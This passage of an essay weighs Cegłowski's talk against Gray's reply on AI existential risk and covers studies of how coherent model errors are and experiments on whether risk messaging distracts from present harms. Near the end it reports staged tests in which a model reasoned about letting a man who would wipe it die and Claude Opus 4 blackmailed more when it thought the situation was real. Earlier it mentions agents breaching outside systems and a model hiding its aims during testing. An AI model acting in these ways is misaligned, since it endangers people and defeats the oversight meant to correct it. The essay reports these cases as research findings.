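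Another commenter found it absurd to say that capable agents become less coherent, given that the whole industry is trying to build agents that can keep working on long tasks. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimates have risen from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The researcher who defended the study replied that companies are reducing total error, but that this doesn't determine whether the remaining errors are consistent. Both can be right, but how often a machine succeeds at long tasks matters more than how consistent its errors are if we want to know whether it could carry out a long and dangerous plan.

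### Accidents instead of plots

Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues think future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

If this is right, one route to catastrophe becomes less likely. A machine whose unintended aims changed from one attempt to the next would struggle to carry out a plot lasting months, and its copies would have trouble cooperating. Sohl-Dickstein adds that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent machine with bad aims might seem cooperative until it turned on us.

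But small consistent errors can add up while larger random ones cancel out. Suppose 10,000 copies of a machine each depart from their owners' wishes by an average of 0.01 in the same direction, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single copy has a squared bias of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.01, so it is 99% incoherent. The copies' combined departure averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so the group is only 1% incoherent. Someone who examined a single copy could easily miss the shared tendency.

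The study also provides little evidence about machines that learn the wrong goal because their developers rewarded it. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks, which have definite right answers, involved no serious mistake of this kind. They worry that if developers chose a training goal badly, the difference between it and the intended goal would account for most of the error as models improve. Suppose this difference produces a constant squared bias of 0.09, and the model has no other bias. When the variance is also 0.09, the model is 50% incoherent. If better training reduces the variance to 0.01, incoherence falls to 10%, and the model pursues the wrong goal more reliably. This is close to the danger Bostrom described, so the researchers want more work on badly chosen training goals.

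A machine that concealed its aims would also be hard to detect with this method. One of the researchers said that such a machine's behaviour would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome we didn't want. But the bias would appear only when the machine acted on its aims. If it gave the right answers throughout testing, there would be no errors to analyse.

Even if most failures are accidents, the harm they do depends on what the machine controls. An agent that breaks into a computer system by mistake can do as much damage as one that does it deliberately, and in 2026 AI agents got into outside systems without authorisation. People can usually recover from an accident because nothing is working to stop them. An accident could be an existential catastrophe only if the machine controlled something that could cause irreparable harm before anyone could intervene, such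 as nuclear weapons or a laboratory that makes dangerous viruses. Incoherence makes catastrophe less likely without ruling it out, and it is a reason to keep unreliable machines away from such weapons and laboratories. Idleness was harmless in Cegłowski's roommate, who played World of Warcraft all day, but it could be dangerous in a machine responsible for a reactor.

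## Arguments from the conduct of those who are alarmed

In the second half of his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski says he thinks the behaviour of people who fear AI should make us hesitate to believe them, even if we can't fault their arguments.

He distinguishes two ways of judging a strange claim. Suppose people in funny robes come to your door and say a UFO will visit Earth in two years and humanity has to get ready. If you take the inside view, you judge the argument on its merits. You ask how they know about the UFO and why it is coming, and after an hour you are completely convinced. If you take the outside view, you judge the argument by its form and the company it keeps. Your visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so they are probably a cult, however good their argument seems.

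In MIRI's reply, Gray accepts that most people who expected the world to be transformed soon have been wrong, but thinks that appearances matter only until we have heard the arguments, because "argument screens off evidence from authority". For example, a restaurant's dirty windows are some evidence that its kitchen is dirty too. They tell us little once an inspector has examined the kitchen thoroughly, but they still matter if the inspector only glanced through the door. Gray's reply therefore depends on how well we can inspect the argument.

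Gray also objects that taking the outside view would mean dismissing people who turn out to be right. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, someone taking the outside view would have rejected his claim along with everyone else's. People could watch the Wrights' aeroplane fly and measure Borlaug's harvests, but Gray admits that we can't rely on experiments in the same way for existential risks. He concludes that we must not miss the rare strange claim that is true, but the lack of experiments also makes that claim harder to recognise.

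Cegłowski's own opening story supports Gray to some extent. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Though this sounds like a prophecy of doom, physicists at Los Alamos did the calculations and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski calls the concern legitimate, and says the physicists could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. He thinks we understand minds about as well as seventeenth-century alchemists understood chemistry. If so, we should distrust both confident predictions of catastrophe and confident reassurance.

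### Listeners who are easily persuaded

Cegłowski has a personal reason for caution. When he lived in Vermont, he listened to a radio show about conspiracy theories while driving home at night, and he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He later came across an essay by Scott Alexander on "epistemic learned helplessness". By Cegłowski's account, the young Alexander read alternative histories by cranks and found them utterly convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and so on. The histories contradicted one another, so they couldn't all be true, and Alexander concluded that he was too easily persuaded to trust his own judgement.

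Suppose one strange claim in a hundred is true, and two listeners are each convinced by the arguments for 90% of the true claims. The careful listener is also convinced by the arguments for 5% of the false ones, so when she is convinced, the chance that the claim is true rises from 1% to about 15%. The persuadable listener is convinced by the arguments for 80% of the false ones, so when he is convinced, the chance rises to only 1.1%, although he may feel certain.

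Gray uses much the same standard when he says that a useful argument is more likely to work if its conclusion is true. The argument for catastrophe could meet this standard for one listener but not for another, so someone like Cegłowski can reasonably keep giving weight to appearances after hearing the arguments.

But the same caution applies to Cegłowski's talk, which is funny, persuasive and, he says, meant to "vaccinate" his audience. A persuadable listener would do better to ask what people with relevant knowledge think than to come away confident that AI is safe. That outside view has become less favourable to Cegłowski. Gray could already name Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and several other leading researchers as evidence that the concern was respectable. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics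 and nuclear war. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions that statement and a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

The AI developers and company heads who are alarmed have little in common with the visitors in robes, although knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects, and company heads may benefit if people think their products are immensely powerful.

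### Religion and enormous numbers

Cegłowski calls the belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". In his account, the imagined machine is all-powerful, all-knowing, and either a benevolent God or the Devil. Its believers feel they must act now, and they need money. He also counts four ways the belief offers immortality, from medical nanotechnology to the backups that might exist if our world is a computer simulation. He says these ideas are hard to uproot because they appeal to religious instincts. The comparison has lasted. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how people discuss risk in public, describes a *Washington Post* article whose critics thought that such claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

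Gray answers that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that we tell them apart by their arguments and results. The comparison is a little generous to his own side, because medicine has cured people and nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. But the religious explanation is also incomplete, because a wish to live for ever might lead people to expect a kind machine but doesn't explain why so many of them expect to be killed.

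Cegłowski also says that anyone persuaded by AI risk has to accept a set of other ideas, including nanotechnology, uploaded minds and the colonisation of the galaxy. Gray replies that these beliefs often go together but are separate. Someone could fear AI and still think nanotechnology is unfeasible. That seems right, since a machine could do enormous harm with ordinary weapons and viruses.

Cegłowski's more serious complaint is that alarmists multiply "enormous numbers" by "tiny probabilities". He quotes a passage in which Bostrom represents the happiness of each possible future life by a teardrop and calculates that the tears could refill the oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. With stakes like these, almost any chance of helping outweighs everything else. If 10^30 future lives depend on us, even a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving them is worth ten billion lives on average,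 more than the number of people now alive. Cegłowski fears that people who reason like this will neglect malaria and poverty. He says people heard the same argument under communism, when they had to put up with shortages because fixing the world came first.

Gray replies to this part of the talk that pivotal times have occurred before, so enough evidence should be able to convince us that we live in one. He doesn't defend the multiplication, but the case for concern doesn't need it. If the chance of extinction is 5%, the expected loss is 400 million of the people alive today, without counting anyone unborn. A researcher who reduced that chance by only one in a billion would save eight lives on average, which is an ordinary reason to do a job. Cegłowski's complaint works against people who think the risk is minute and want to give it priority anyway. To answer people who think it is 5%, he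 has to show that their estimate is much too high, and he can't do that by pointing to their conduct.

### Taking over the world first

Cegłowski also worries about how the belief affects powerful people. Intelligent people who expect a superintelligence to take over the world may decide that they should take over first. He says some believers in Silicon Valley seem to treat Bostrom's list of six superpowers, which includes strategising and social manipulation, as a checklist for themselves. He calls this "AI cosplay". His favourite example is Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now heads OpenAI.

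Gray agrees that it is dangerous to treat people as pawns, but he isn't convinced that people interested in AI risk do this more than other programmers. He adds that nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security based on whether they liked the temperament of Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb.

This is a good answer if we want to know whether the risk is real. It doesn't show whether spreading the idea does more good than harm, because a true belief can also make people behave badly. Someone who is sure that a rival will build a superintelligence has a reason to build one sooner. But if the people in charge of AI are reckless and hungry for power, we have more reason to fear what they build.

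Cegłowski recommends the science fiction of Stanisław Lem as a cure for this kind of grandiosity. Gray responds with a passage from Lem's novel *The Investigation* (1959), in which a character describes two rival powers that hand more and more control to huge electronic brains. Each brain first demands to be made bigger. Gray doesn't claim that Lem believed this would happen.

### Distraction from present harms

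By 2016, technology companies had started selling microphones for people's homes, and Cegłowski expected the recordings to be used to train neural networks. He thought the industry had created "a very powerful system of social control" and that the people running it were "distracted by a crazy idea". To him, it was as if the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had forgotten that they were also making nuclear weapons.

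Gray replies that the long-term problems look harder and so need an early start. He also thinks attention to one danger will probably draw attention to related ones, but he offers no evidence for this, and many people have since taken the opposite view. A *Nature* editorial in 2023 urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

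Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

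The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
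| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously and did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The June figure is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so it is evidence against a fall as large as May's. In June, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

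A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes that the claim that worry about existential risk distracts from present problems "simply is not true". It notes that Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" and so was unlikely to be biased towards this result. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

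Her wording fits the evidence better. The participants could worry about both kinds of harm because rating one highly didn't require them to rate the other lower. But legislatures have limited time, and foundations have limited money. To learn whether attention to existential risk takes resources away from other problems, we would have to check, for example, whether funders who took it up gave less to research on privacy, or whether bills on surveillance lost time to bills on advanced AI. Five headlines also can't show the effect of years of news coverage.

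The experiments also tested members of the public, while Cegłowski criticised the people who run the industry. The same limit applies to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), in which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for advocacy and policy organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action. In their view, people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp, so they respond more to concerns about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the warnings may be too weak to distract the public much, but could still influence a few executives and funders.

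### What experiments can now test

Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". When Boing Boing recommended the talk in June 2026, it quoted this line without the last four words. The omission matters because the technology has changed a great deal in ten years. Cegłowski doesn't appear to have publicly revised his view. His text still had no postscript or correction in July 2026, though we can't infer from that what he now thinks.

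Gray agreed in 2017 that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". Researchers can now test parts of the argument on real systems, as they have done with persuasion and the consistency of models' errors. They can also stage situations in which harmful behaviour would help a model reach a goal. The software developer Simon Willison quotes from an Anthropic study of this kind. In one scenario, a model reasoned that it should cancel an emergency call-out so that nobody would rescue a man who was going to have an AI wiped.

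Anthropic acknowledged that its artificial prompts placed a lot of important information close together, which may have made the harmful option unusually obvious. Staged tests can also understate the risk. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often when its reasoning included a statement that the situation was real, so a model may behave better in a test it recognises than in ordinary use. It would also be unsafe to build a superintelligence to test whether it would overpower humanity.
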